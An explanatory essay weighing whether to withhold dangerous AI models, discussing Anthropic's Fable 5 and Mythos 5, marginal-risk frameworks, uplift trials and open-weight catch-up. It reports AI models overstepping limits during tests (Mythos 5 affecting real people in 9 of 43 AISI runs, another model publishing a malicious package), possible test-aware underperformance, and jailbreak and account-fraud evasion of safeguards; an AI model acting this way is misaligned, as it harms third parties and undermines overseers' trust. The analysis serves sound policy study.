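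The inference also depends on the April claim having been unconditional, which it was not. Anthropic said in April what would have to change before it released such a model widely, so it had told people to expect a release after new safeguards. The warning did not mean that the public could never safely use a model of this class.

The quick release does raise a different suspicion, that commercial pressure led Anthropic to release a dangerous model too early. Anthropic decided for itself when its condition had been met, and by June it had strong commercial reasons to say yes. It had filed to sell shares to the public, and OpenAI was already selling GPT-5.5. If Anthropic did release the model too early, its mistake was in June, and the April warning could still have been correct.

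### Had the safeguards changed the risk?

Anthropic inferred that Fable 5 was safe to release because safeguards had reduced its risks to about those of models already on sale. This inference holds only if the safeguards block dangerous requests, even when skilled people try to get round them. If attackers do get through, Anthropic has to notice them before they cause much harm. It also has to keep Mythos 5 away from people who would misuse it.

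The tests support the first condition well but are weaker evidence for the second. Suppose skilled testers find universal jailbreaks at random but at a steady average rate. If they find none in 1,000 hours, we can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about one per 330 hours. A hundred determined attackers could put in that much time in half a day. Testers inside and outside Anthropic had spent thousands of hours in total, which lowers that upper limit, but AISI's progress suggests that testers were not far from finding a universal jailbreak.

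Anthropic therefore relied heavily on the third condition. It wanted universal jailbreaks to take so much time and effort to find that it could catch people before they used one at scale. This is a sensible plan, but Anthropic had published much less evidence about how quickly it catches attackers than about how often the classifiers block them.

The government had good reason to worry about who was using the models. Anthropic was already trying to keep out users in hostile countries, but its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) shows how often people got round such controls. People linked to the Chinese company Alibaba had used one pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts to access Claude, and Moonshot had used 5,380. Both mostly wanted Claude's answers for training their own models. Anthropic had seen no such attempts on Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview. A hostile government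 could probably have got an account for Fable 5 in the same way, but how useful it would have been depends on the safeguards.

The changes in the verdicts on the model did not require any change to its weights. On 9 June Anthropic considered the model safe for the public with one set of classifiers, and safe without some of those classifiers only for a small group of defenders. The government disagreed on 12 June, then approved the model on 30 June. The government official's remark about strengthening security systems first adds another condition, because the same model can do less damage once people have repaired the software it would attack. A claim that a model is dangerous is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the safeguards, the users, the state of the defences and the date.

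### What harm has anyone documented since July?

Anthropic's September report is the main evidence about misuse. It covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, some of them serious. A group linked to Russian espionage used Claude in attacks on more than 20 organisations, most of them in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Criminals thought to belong to the ShinyHunters extortion gang used Claude to steal data from companies and their customers. But the people in these cases used the Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos.

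Zhipu, a Chinese AI company, tried to misuse Fable by copying its hacking skills into Zhipu's own model. Fable's safeguards got in the way, and Zhipu eventually gave up. It moved to Claude Opus 4.6 and a model from another American developer because, according to Anthropic, its staff judged those models' safeguards to be weaker. This is some of the best evidence that Fable's safeguards worked against a capable opponent, but it also shows their limits, since they couldn't stop Zhipu from using other models.

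The absence of other cases is harder to interpret. Anthropic can report only the misuse it notices, and it has an interest in the result. Fable 5 had also been public for only about two months by the end of August. Martin (2026), in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations*, points out that the report gives no overall figures for the misuse the company detects, so readers can't compare Fable with the older models. Many criminals may not have needed a stronger model. Anthropic wrote that AI's help with every stage of an attack, from choosing targets to sorting stolen data, was a more pronounced risk than its ability to produce exploits at scale. That makes Anthropic's April warning look somewhat less central, because the best evidence about Mythos Preview had concerned exploits.

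The report stops before the later versions came out. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) describes the launch of Fable 5.1 in early September, with Mythos 5.1 still limited to vetted partners. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 followed in November. News coverage up to early December does not seem to include any confirmed misuse of these versions. In October, The Hacker News' *CyberXero Uses Claude Code in Campaign That Stole Over 628,000 Ukrainian Records* (2026) described how thieves used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to help steal from four Ukrainian organisations. But the tool can run several Claude models, so this isn't evidence that the thieves used Fable.

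Meanwhile, Anthropic has been relaxing the restrictions. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing, and about 60% fewer in cybersecurity. Anthropic says that the safeguards are just as robust. That could be true if the classifiers have become better at recognising harmless requests, but they would also block fewer requests if they had simply become more lenient. To know which happened, outsiders would need to know how many dangerous requests each version misses. Companies that use Claude's business service can now also use Mythos 5.2 to scan code for flaws without joining the programme for vetted users.

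The clearest documented harm from Mythos 5 itself happened during testing. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes an exercise in which AISI asked the model to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI had turned on internet access, and the model ran without the public version's cybersecurity safeguards. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. No user had asked it to do this, so Fable's classifiers against misuse would only partly address the problem.

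Keeping a model from the public does not prevent accidents during testing. Anthropic found four other cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during tests (*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, 2026). At least one involved an early version of Opus 4.6, months before Fable 5 existed. *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack* (Alspach, 2026) reports that one model published a malicious software package that ended up on 15 real systems, and that another scanned about 9,000 targets.

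It can be hard even to establish that an AI was involved. Several major American systems failed within six days in November. *The Trump White House is starting to admit AI is breaking the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin blamed superintelligent AI for them. A day later, *‘This, I’m sorry to say, is just the opening chapter’* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported that Secretary of State Marco Rubio had said the country was "not under systemic attack". If investigators did trace such a failure to an AI, they would still need to find out which model it was, whether its safeguards had failed, and whether the attackers could have done the same with a model already on sale.

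## How much harm does withholding prevent, and what does it cost?

Withholding a model can prevent only the harm that its release would add to the harm people could do anyway. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) call this added harm the marginal risk in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. If attackers can do the same damage with a model that is already on sale, withholding a new one doesn't prevent that damage. The paper is about open weights, but the idea applies to any kind of release.

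"Too dangerous to release" therefore always involves a comparison. A model that explains how a virus spreads adds little risk if Wikipedia has the same explanation. To find the marginal risk, Kapoor and colleagues recommend six steps:

1. Say who the attackers are, what resources they have and how they would use the model.
2. Find out how much of this harm happens already.
3. Find out what protects people from it now.
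4. Look for evidence of what the model would add.
5. Ask how easily new defences could deal with the addition.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

They checked seven earlier studies of misuse against this list and found six incomplete. Those six could still have been right, but they had not shown that open models made misuse worse.

The answer also varies by harm. In 2024 Kapoor and colleagues thought open models' ability to find software flaws added little risk, because hackers already had automated tools and defenders could use the same models. They thought the added risk from fake sexual images of real people was considerable, because open image generators made these much easier to produce than Photoshop had. In judging the hacking risk, they assumed that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence, but Claude Mythos Preview put that assumption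 in doubt two years later.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (November 2026) says that most evaluations still don't systematically compare a new model with what is already available. It also says that a comparison on release day isn't enough for open-weight models, because people can later retrain them in ways that weaken their safeguards.

Companies can also use marginal risk as a bad excuse for releasing a model. If two companies have equally capable models, whichever releases second adds almost no risk. Each can then justify its own release by saying that the other was about to release too, and the public faces a risk that neither company takes responsibility for.

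### Whom does withholding delay?

Withholding a model delays only the people who can't get something as good elsewhere. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) analyses this mathematically for three groups. Skilled attackers, such as spy agencies and organised criminals, can steal a model's weights, buy access through intermediaries or use a rival foreign model. Defenders, including small companies and the volunteers who maintain free software, often don't have these options. Casual attackers would misuse a model that was easy to get, but won't go to much trouble to find one.

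Each group finds a substitute, meaning another model good enough for the same task, at a constant yearly rate *r*. Someone who has no substitute yet is therefore as likely to find one next month as they were last month. The average wait is 1/*r* years, and the chance of still having no substitute after *t* years is *e*^(−*r* × *t*), where *e* is about 2.718. When a group has several independent routes to a substitute, *r* is the sum of their rates.

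Commey assumes a rate of 0.95 a year for skilled attackers (an average wait of just over a year) and 0.70 a year for defenders (about 17 months). Nobody has measured either rate.

If the developer releases the model, everyone has it at once. Release therefore helps a group only to the extent that the group would otherwise have gone without. For each group, the gain is the model's usefulness multiplied by exp(−*r* × *t*). If the model is equally useful to everyone, with a usefulness of 1, the gains after one year are:

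| Group | Yearly rate | Chance of having a substitute anyway | What release adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled attackers | 0.95 | 61% | 0.39 |
| Defenders | 0.70 | 50% | 0.50 |
| Casual attackers | About 0 | About 0% | Nearly 1 |

Defenders gain more from release than skilled attackers do because they would have waited longer for a substitute. Commey also proves more generally that, under withholding, skilled attackers have the capability for longer than defenders if and only if they obtain substitutes at a higher rate. The calculation gives earlier years more weight. At Commey's discount rate of 35% a year, withholding gives skilled attackers the equivalent of 2.09 years with the capability and defenders 1.90, while immediate release would give both groups 2.86.

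Withholding reduces skilled attackers' time with the capability by about 27% and defenders' time by 33%, so it sets back both groups rather than helping attackers. Whether it is worthwhile depends on how much harm attackers do with the model and how much defenders prevent. It also depends on casual attackers, who gain the most from release.

### How the verdict flips

Commey gives a formula for weighing these gains but no values for the weights, so the values in this example are illustrative. Suppose two people agree that a unit of capability does 2 units of good in defenders' hands and 1 unit of harm in skilled attackers' hands, and that losing the ability to recall the model counts as 0.2 units of harm. They disagree only about casual attackers. One thinks a unit of capability in their hands does 0.3 units of harm, and the other thinks it does 0.5.

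| | Casual misuse weighted 0.3 | Casual misuse weighted 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Good done by defenders | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Harm by skilled attackers | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| Harm by casual attackers | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Cost of irreversibility | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Total harm | 0.89 | 1.09 |
| Better choice | Release | Withhold |

The verdict changes when the weight on casual misuse passes about 0.41. A disagreement about that weight could be partly factual, unlike the earlier one between Ruth and Ben. Researchers could study how much damage an unskilled person does with a hacking model, but Commey lists this among the quantities that nobody has measured.

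The choice also depends on how far ahead people look. With the same weights, the person who chose 0.5 would favour release if they looked only six months ahead (1.41 units of good against 1.32 of harm). The person who chose 0.3 would favour withholding if they looked two years ahead (0.49 units of good against 0.65 of harm). By then most defenders and skilled attackers would have found a substitute, so release would mainly help casual attackers.

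Commey's paper includes cases where the argument for release fails even without casual attackers. If defenders find substitutes much faster than skilled attackers, at rates of 1.5 and 0.2, attackers gain nearly four times as much from release as defenders do. If the model is five times as useful for attack as for defence, attackers can gain more from release than defenders even when they find substitutes much faster.

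A fuller version of the model compares permanent restriction, a head start for chosen defenders followed by release, immediate open weights with safeguards, and open weights with almost none. With Commey's starting assumptions, the head start does best and open weights with safeguards come a close second. But when Commey tried 2,048 combinations of assumptions, open weights with safeguards did best in 43.6% of them, the head start in 31.3%, permanent restriction in 18.3% and open weights with almost no safeguards in 6.8%. These percentages depend on which combinations Commey chose to try, so they are not the chances that each policy is right. With a wider range of assumptions, permanent restriction did best in 32.3%.

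Safeguards on open weights did well although skilled attackers can remove them, because the model assumes that they still put off many casual attackers.

Developers therefore can't use the model to decide what to do. But it shows that the argument that withholding gains time is incomplete until somebody specifies who is waiting and what the others do meanwhile. It also compares restriction with releasing downloadable weights, the choice OpenAI faced with GPT-2. Anthropic's alternative to restricting Mythos Preview was to sell access, which it could later have withdrawn. It never proposed to publish the weights.

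### When does a head start work?

Project Glasswing gave selected defenders the model before other people could get anything like it. According to Commey's analysis, such a head start protects people only if the defenders install their fixes before attackers find a substitute and before the general release.

The chance that a typical defender finishes in time is *d*/(*d* + *a*) × (1 − exp(−(*d* + *a*) × *t*)), where *d* is the yearly rate at which defenders finish, *a* is the yearly rate at which attackers find a substitute, and *t* is the length of the head start in years. Commey assumes that defenders need just under five months on average, a rate of 2.5 a year. If the attackers' rate is 0.95, the chance is 60% with a six-month head start and 70% with a one-year head start. Even with an unlimited head start it is only 72%, because attackers sometimes find a substitute first. If defenders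 need two years on average and attackers only three months, a one-year head start gives defenders about an 11% chance, and extending it hardly helps.

A repair protects users only once they receive it. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, reports an Epoch AI test on the Firefox browser, whose developers had published the code for some security fixes before users received the updates. GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from Zhipu (also known as Z.ai), used those fixes to produce working exploits for six unrepaired releases of the browser, for roughly $1,000 each. Repairs can also be slow to appear. By Garrity's count, most of the flaws on Anthropic's public list were still unfixed almost five months after Project Glasswing began.

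People disagree about whether attackers or defenders adapt faster. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* quotes Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, arguing that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. A critic, Papadatos, replied that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Both could be right. A good defence may eventually spread widely, but a hospital that updates its computers once a year gets little from a six-month head start.

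### Choices that nobody can undo

A developer can take a hosted model offline within hours, as Anthropic did with Claude Fable 5, but it can't recall published weights. Some effects of hosted access remain after a shutdown, such as stolen data and exploits that users have already written, but users can no longer use the hosted model to add to them.

When a choice is irreversible, it can be sensible to wait even if acting now would do more good than harm on average. Suppose that a model has an 80% chance of being harmless, in which case publishing it would be worth 100 units, and a 20% chance of being harmful, in which case publishing it would cost 300. In six months the developer will know which it is. Waiting reduces the benefit from 100 to 90. If the developer instead sells access now and withdraws the model when trouble starts, the harm is only 30. (All these numbers are invented, and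 for simplicity hosted access is as useful as open weights.)

| Choice | If harmless (80%) | If harmful (20%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish the weights now | +100 | −300 | +20 |
| Wait six months, then decide | +90 | 0 | +72 |
| Sell access now, withdraw if harmful | +100 | −30 | +74 |

Publishing now is better than never publishing, but waiting is much better than either because the developer can still avoid the bad outcome. Economists call this benefit option value. Hosted access is slightly better than waiting because the developer can reverse that decision too.

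Waiting is worth this much only because the developer learns something. If it learned nothing in six months, publishing then would be worth 12 units instead of 20. So it mattered that OpenAI studied GPT-2 during its nine-month delay. A developer may learn more from a limited release than from keeping the model to itself, because real users do things that testers don't think of.

### What does withholding cost?

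Marginal risk alone does not show whether a developer should release a model. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their six steps leave out the benefits of release and what people lose when a developer withholds a model.

The most obvious loss from withholding a model is everything else it could have done. *5 Takes on Mythos*, an essay written soon after the April announcement, points out that Mythos Preview was a general-purpose model, although newspapers mostly treated it as a story about hacking. Anthropic withheld it because of one ability, so most customers also went without its improvements in programming and other work. The June arrangement reduced this loss by giving the public the new model with some requests blocked. Open weights have further benefits that hosted access can't fully replace. A hospital can run an open model without sending patients' records to another company,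 and researchers can adapt one to a language that its developer neglected.

Developers lose revenue too, and the essay argues that a company that has spent over a billion dollars training a model is unlikely to withhold it just for publicity. But restriction can also be profitable. Commey notes that it protects subscription income and keeps customers dependent on the developer, while a company that publishes weights may gain popularity and leave others to bear the harm from misuse. A developer's interests are therefore a poor guide to what is best for everyone.

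Restricting access leaves some defenders without the model. In April, *5 Takes on Mythos* reported that no company or government in Europe was known to have access to Mythos Preview, although people there used much of the same software as Anthropic's partners. Daniel Stenberg accepted an offer of access for curl but never received it. Restriction also means a private company chooses whom to protect first, which raises the separate question of who should make such decisions.

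Safeguards can hinder defenders even when they have access to a model. In July 2026 Hugging Face disclosed that an AI agent had broken into part of its systems. By Commey's account, its security team first asked leading commercial models to help analyse the attack, but they refused because the requests contained real attack commands. The team then used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, to go through more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker. It ran the model on its own machines, which also kept sensitive evidence inside the company. Hugging Face recommended keeping an approved model of one's own ready for such emergencies, but did not conclude that the commercial models should drop their safeguards.

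The break-in also shows that using a withheld model internally still carries risk. OpenAI's investigation found that IM1, a research model used only within the company, was mainly responsible. OpenAI had been running it with reduced safeguards to test its hacking abilities. Commey points out that releasing IM1 would not necessarily have prevented the break-in. But a developer that keeps using a withheld model has to weigh this risk against the misuse that withholding prevents.

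Withholding also reduces outside scrutiny. Kapoor and colleagues argue that independent researchers often notice harms that developers miss, and that some safety research is impossible without the weights. Publishing the weights does not guarantee this scrutiny, because researchers may also need the training data. A developer can also give outsiders access without a public release.

### How soon do others catch up?

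Withholding a model has smaller benefits and drawbacks once people can get an equivalent one elsewhere. A rival can offer a hosted equivalent almost immediately. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, the same month Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. GPT-5.5 scored 162 on Epoch AI's index of hacking ability, and Mythos Preview scored 165 (summarised in Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). OpenAI can still block dangerous requests to GPT-5.5, but nobody can block them on every copy of an open-weight model.

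Researchers measured the gap between open and closed models in several ways in 2026. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* used hacking tests, and Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, used Epoch AI's index. Epoch AI also measured general ability. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counted back from the day a model's weights became public to the day a commercial model first reached the same score. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on public and private tests.

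| Source | Ability | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, July | Hacking | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 in 2025 |
| Barry, October | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, May | General | 4 months on average |
| Raschka, December | General | Roughly 2 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | General, public tests | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | General, private tests | 8 to 10 months |

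The last two rows suggest that public tests overstate the abilities of open models, perhaps because developers can train on material that resembles the questions. AISI, however, thought it had probably underestimated the open models slightly, because it had not tried hard to get their best performance. The gaps also start at a closed model's release, but its developer may have had the model for months before that, so the developer's private lead can be longer.

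In December 2026, an open-weight model matched one that Anthropic was still restricting at hacking. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compared Moonshot's model with Claude Mythos 5 on three simulated company networks. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that Kimi completed the whole attack on a small network in 3 of 10 attempts, and Mythos 5 in 2 of 10. On a harder version, Kimi succeeded once and Mythos 5 came close. These differences are too small to show that Kimi is better. Kimi never refused a task, and each successful attack cost about $42.

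Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November, just under five months after Anthropic launched Mythos 5 on 9 June. The gap for Mythos Preview was about seven months, if Kimi is at least as good as that earlier model. *5 Takes on Mythos* had called a gap of one to two years more realistic. However, the simulated networks had no human defenders, and the tests on them did not separately measure the ability to write new exploits, where the evidence about Mythos Preview was strongest. Neither Kimi nor Mythos 5 could complete AISI's hardest network, though two newer OpenAI models had done so.

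These dates suggest that Commey's rates are too low for hacking. They also reveal a weakness in Commey's model, which assumes that each group finds a substitute independently. When Moonshot published Kimi's weights, everyone could download them on the same day, including casual attackers, to whom the model gives almost no chance of finding a substitute. Not all of them could run Kimi at home, since Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised chips for Kimi K3, an earlier model in the series. But people can often rent an open model from a hosting company.

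If an equivalent open model arrives after seven months, withholding can prevent at most seven months of additional harm from public use of the model, unless defenders use the time well. In the earlier example, releasing Mythos Preview raised the yearly cost of cybercrime by either $5 billion or $50 million, so a seven-month delay would have saved about $3 billion or $30 million. If nobody repaired anything in the meantime, the additional attacks would start seven months later.

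Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, describes a flood of serious flaws that became public in October, which people called "Black October". Lambert, an advocate of open models, thought the risks of AI hacking began to materialise then. He also thought the strain on security teams looked like "the system working", because more people were trying to repair the internet. We can't tell from a count of newly disclosed flaws whether the repairs are keeping up with the attackers. Security teams may have little time to make them, because Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open-weight models to match today's best closed models in 2027.

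## What evidence would support or undermine a claim of danger?

Whether a developer should withhold a model depends partly on numbers that nobody has measured, such as how much damage an unskilled person could do with it, though researchers can measure some of them. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) lists three main kinds of misuse test. Automated tests and experts' attempts to bring out dangerous abilities show what the model can do. The third kind, trials that compare people with and without the model, also helps forecast harm because it measures what people manage to do with the model. The decision also depends on how much risk is acceptable, which no experiment can show.

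### Testing the model

A model may fail a test only because it lacked time or tools, so careful testers state their conditions. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5, given 2.5 million tokens per task, would succeed 80% of the time at hacking tasks that take a human expert 16 minutes, as long as the tasks resembled AISI's own. AISI added that testing with this token limit underestimates what models can do. Someone else could repeat the test and find that the estimate was wrong.

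Looser claims are harder to check. In April 2026 the podcast host Rob Wiblin described Claude Mythos Preview as an AI that could "break into almost any computer on Earth". In *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, he later withdrew the line. Anthropic's evidence was consistent with the claim but did not imply it, because a model might find serious flaws in every major operating system and still be unable to combine enough of them to break in.

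A model may also do worse on a test because it recognises that it is being tested. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) mentions this as a possible reason for a dip in Claude Opus 4.6's results on biological risk.

Even an excellent score can be hard to interpret. In early 2025 OpenAI's o3 beat 94% of expert virologists on questions about laboratory problems in their own specialities, according to METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. But making a virus requires laboratory work, and nobody knows how well such scores predict success at it. The UVA School of Data Science's *Hewlett Foundation Awards $3.4M to Study AI and Biosecurity Risks* describes a new grant to study this question.

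### Do people do better with the model?

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough published trial of this question. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety classifiers. The other 76 had only the internet. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked in a laboratory, with low-risk materials and no human guidance, on tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers registered their main measure in advance, and the scientists who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

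Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed all three core tasks. Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial, points out in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that so few people finished that one or two lucky participants could have changed the result. The 95% confidence interval runs from AI cutting the success rate by three quarters to multiplying it by 2.6. By a standard calculation, a trial would need roughly 300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the success rate.

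The individual tasks were more informative. In the cell culture task, which involved keeping human cells alive over several generations, 69% of people succeeded with AI and 55% without. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is therefore good evidence against a very large effect in mid-2025, but it doesn't rule out a modest one.

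One explanation for the result was that laboratory work takes practical skill that no chatbot can teach. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, read the participants' conversations and notebooks and found another, which was that the models had often given bad advice. In the cloning task, people had to choose the right pieces of DNA before assembling them. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having asked for the right pieces, and only 12 of them (21%) succeeded. But many had also asked for wrong pieces and then used those. Only 29 used both the right pieces and the right method in their last attempt, so up to 41% of those who could have succeeded did. Models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes found in the trial, so a trial that finds little danger can go out of date when a better model arrives.

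Other studies found much larger effects on written and coding tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reported that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without it on biology problems they could solve at a computer. Only ten people did the written tasks, alternating between having AI and not having it, and only 47 did the coding tasks. The models often scored higher alone than when a novice was using them, so people may get more out of them with practice. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that AI made non-experts' odds of writing a workable plan for recovering a virus 4.7 times as high.

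Active Site's result does not contradict these findings, because people can write a much better plan and still fail to carry it out. But AISI may also have laboratory evidence that conflicts with Active Site's result. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports that AISI's internal studies found novices could succeed at hard laboratory tasks. Without the group sizes and success rates, outsiders can't weigh those studies against Active Site's.

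Amazon ran a larger trial before releasing a model, reported in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026). In the trial, 527 participants with limited training planned imaginary chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, some with the model and some with only a search engine. Experts graded the plans without knowing which ones were made with the model. The researchers decided in advance that the model's help would count as material if it raised a score by at least a tenth of the scale, and by more than chance would explain, both for people who started with the model and for people who used it to improve an existing plan.

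Only the radiological plans met this standard. But experts rated the model's instruction at least as good as an expert's in 19% to 69% of the assisted plans, depending on the field. A capability test that measured only the quality of the instruction would have indicated danger in all four fields. Amazon then retrained the model and updated its content filter, and the new version passed the same test. Nobody carried out the plans, so the experts had to guess how likely they were to work.

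AISI commissioned the research organisation RAND to run a trial on hacking. Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, gave AI to half of 157 participants and asked all of them to complete three simulated attacks. Most differences between the groups were not statistically significant. On the easiest attack, AI raised the success rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 among people with technical training. Almost nobody completed the harder attacks, with or without AI. Half of the people with AI had requests refused, so the trial measured the models together with their safeguards. The models were also older and weaker than Mythos Preview, so the results are a poor guide to what novices could have done with it.

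Trials like these are slow. Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million and occupied four people for over a year, and developers launched four leading models while it was running. METR suggests running large trials about twice a year and relying on quicker tests in between. It says this works only if developers can tighten the safeguards after a bad result. Developers can't do that for a model whose weights they have published.

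Even a clear result would leave much of the forecast uncertain. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters and experts to estimate the risk that people would cause a disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 0.7% if a future trial found that AI made novices five times as likely to complete the core tasks. The forecasters evidently thought that a novice would need much more than laboratory skill to cause an outbreak.

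### Baselines, error rates and outside testers

The baseline in a trial should match the question. Comparing a new model with the internet shows how much AI helps, but comparing it with a model people already have comes closer to measuring the risk that its release would add. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial that compared Beam with Kimi K3, which was already available. Twenty people had five hours to plan a laboratory reconstruction of the 1918 influenza virus using one of the two models. The report concludes that neither model gives novices material help, but that is too strong a conclusion from 20 people, one of whom was a significant outlier. The trial did not find a difference between the models, but this is only weak evidence that there was none.

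Baselines also help separate a model's contribution from everything else that changed. Wiblin estimates that Firefox's developers fixed about 25 security flaws a month in 2025. The figure rose to about 65 in February and March 2026, when they had Claude Opus 4.6 and a better system for searching the code, and then to 423 in April, when they also had Mythos Preview. Someone who compared April with 2025 would credit Mythos Preview with improvements that had begun before it arrived.

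Amazon's rule for material help, which required a large effect in two separate comparisons, would rarely raise a false alarm but could easily miss a real danger. A developer that reports that its model passed should therefore say how big an effect the test could have missed. Few developers give readers enough detail to work this out. Gupta and colleagues cite a review in which none of the developers' reports on chemical and biological tests met a standard set of reporting criteria.

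Outside testers have less reason to want a particular answer, and they can compare models from rival companies. For example, Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of AISI's simulated attacks from start to finish. This result reduced the marginal risk that anyone could attribute to Mythos Preview, and Anthropic could not have obtained it by testing only its own models. But outsiders depend on the access they get. AISI tested an early version of Mythos Preview that was weaker than the one Anthropic's partners used.

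### Proving that a secret finding existed

If a developer's best evidence is too dangerous to publish, the developer can publish hashes of it instead. Anthropic did this for some of Mythos Preview's findings, using a standard method, SHA-3. Changing even one letter of a document changes its hash completely, and nobody knows a practical way to write a second document with the same hash.

A hash can therefore show that a developer didn't invent or improve a finding afterwards. Wiblin regards the hashes as a sign of confidence, because Anthropic will lose credibility if it can't back them up. But a developer could still reveal only its best findings. If it publishes 100 hashes and later reveals 60 impressive reports, the other 40 might describe unrepaired flaws, or they might be false alarms. The developer can close this loophole by saying how many findings it has committed to and when it will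 reveal them all, and by agreeing that people may count any missing ones as failures.

Hashes only bear on what the model found. They are no evidence about how many criminals would have used it.

### The problem of the successful warning

If a developer withholds a model and nothing bad happens, the developer can say that it averted a disaster, and its critics can say that there was never any danger. We would expect to see no harm in either case, so the absence of harm gives no reason to prefer either explanation.

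Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, makes this precise. Say that the chance that a model is dangerous starts at 50%. If it is dangerous, a release will lead to a visible major attack within six months with probability 0.6. If it isn't, the probability is 0.1, because someone might carry out such an attack with other tools. The chance of seeing no attack is then 0.4 for a dangerous model and 0.9 for a harmless one. After a quiet six months, the probability that the model is dangerous is:

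(0.5 × 0.4) / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.2 / 0.65 = 31%

This assumes that people notice every attack and can tell whether a model was involved. If they notice and trace only a third of attacks, the chance of identifying one falls to 0.2 for a dangerous model and about 0.03 for a harmless one. Six months without an identified attack then lowers the probability of danger only to 45%.

| What happens in six months | Chance if dangerous | Chance if harmless | Probability of danger afterwards |
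|---|---|---|---|
| Released, all attacks visible, none seen | 40% | 90% | 31% |
| Released, a third of attacks visible, none seen | 80% | 97% | 45% |
| Released, all attacks visible, one seen | 60% | 10% | 86% |
| Withheld, none seen | 90% | 90% | 50% |

If the developer withholds the model, attackers can use only their other tools. The chance of a quiet six months is then 90% whether or not the model is dangerous, so observing one leaves the probability of danger at 50%.

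Poor detection makes it much slower to clear a model. With every attack visible, three quiet half-years would bring the probability of danger below 10%. With a third visible, it would take twelve, or six years, and by then people would have stopped caring about the model. One visible attack, on the other hand, raises the probability to 86% in either case. (These figures are invented, and the calculation for longer periods assumes that attackers and defenders don't change.)

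A comparable model that has already been released can provide some of the missing evidence. For Mythos Preview, the obvious comparison was GPT-5.5, and sceptics pointed out that no visible disaster had followed its release. Wiblin lists other explanations for this: GPT-5.5's safeguards may have worked, most break-ins may have gone unnoticed, criminals may have been slow to change their habits, or Mythos Preview may have been much more capable than GPT-5.5. Each explanation can be partly checked. For example, OpenAI could report how many dangerous requests it had blocked.

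Kimi K3.1 Pro, the open-weight model that roughly matched Claude Mythos 5 in AISI's tests, may be a better comparison. But it came out in November 2026, after defenders had had months to repair flaws that Mythos Preview found. A year with few serious cyberattacks after Kimi's release would be evidence that such models do little harm once defenders have had time to prepare. It would be weaker evidence about what would have happened if Mythos Preview had been released in April.

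An averted disaster should also leave evidence. If withholding Mythos Preview gave defenders time to fix dangerous flaws, some attackers should later try to exploit those flaws against people who haven't installed the fixes. If nobody ever does, the flaws probably mattered less than Anthropic thought. If a developer treats both attacks and the absence of attacks as proof that it was right, its claim can't be tested.

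### SATAN and the trouble with track records

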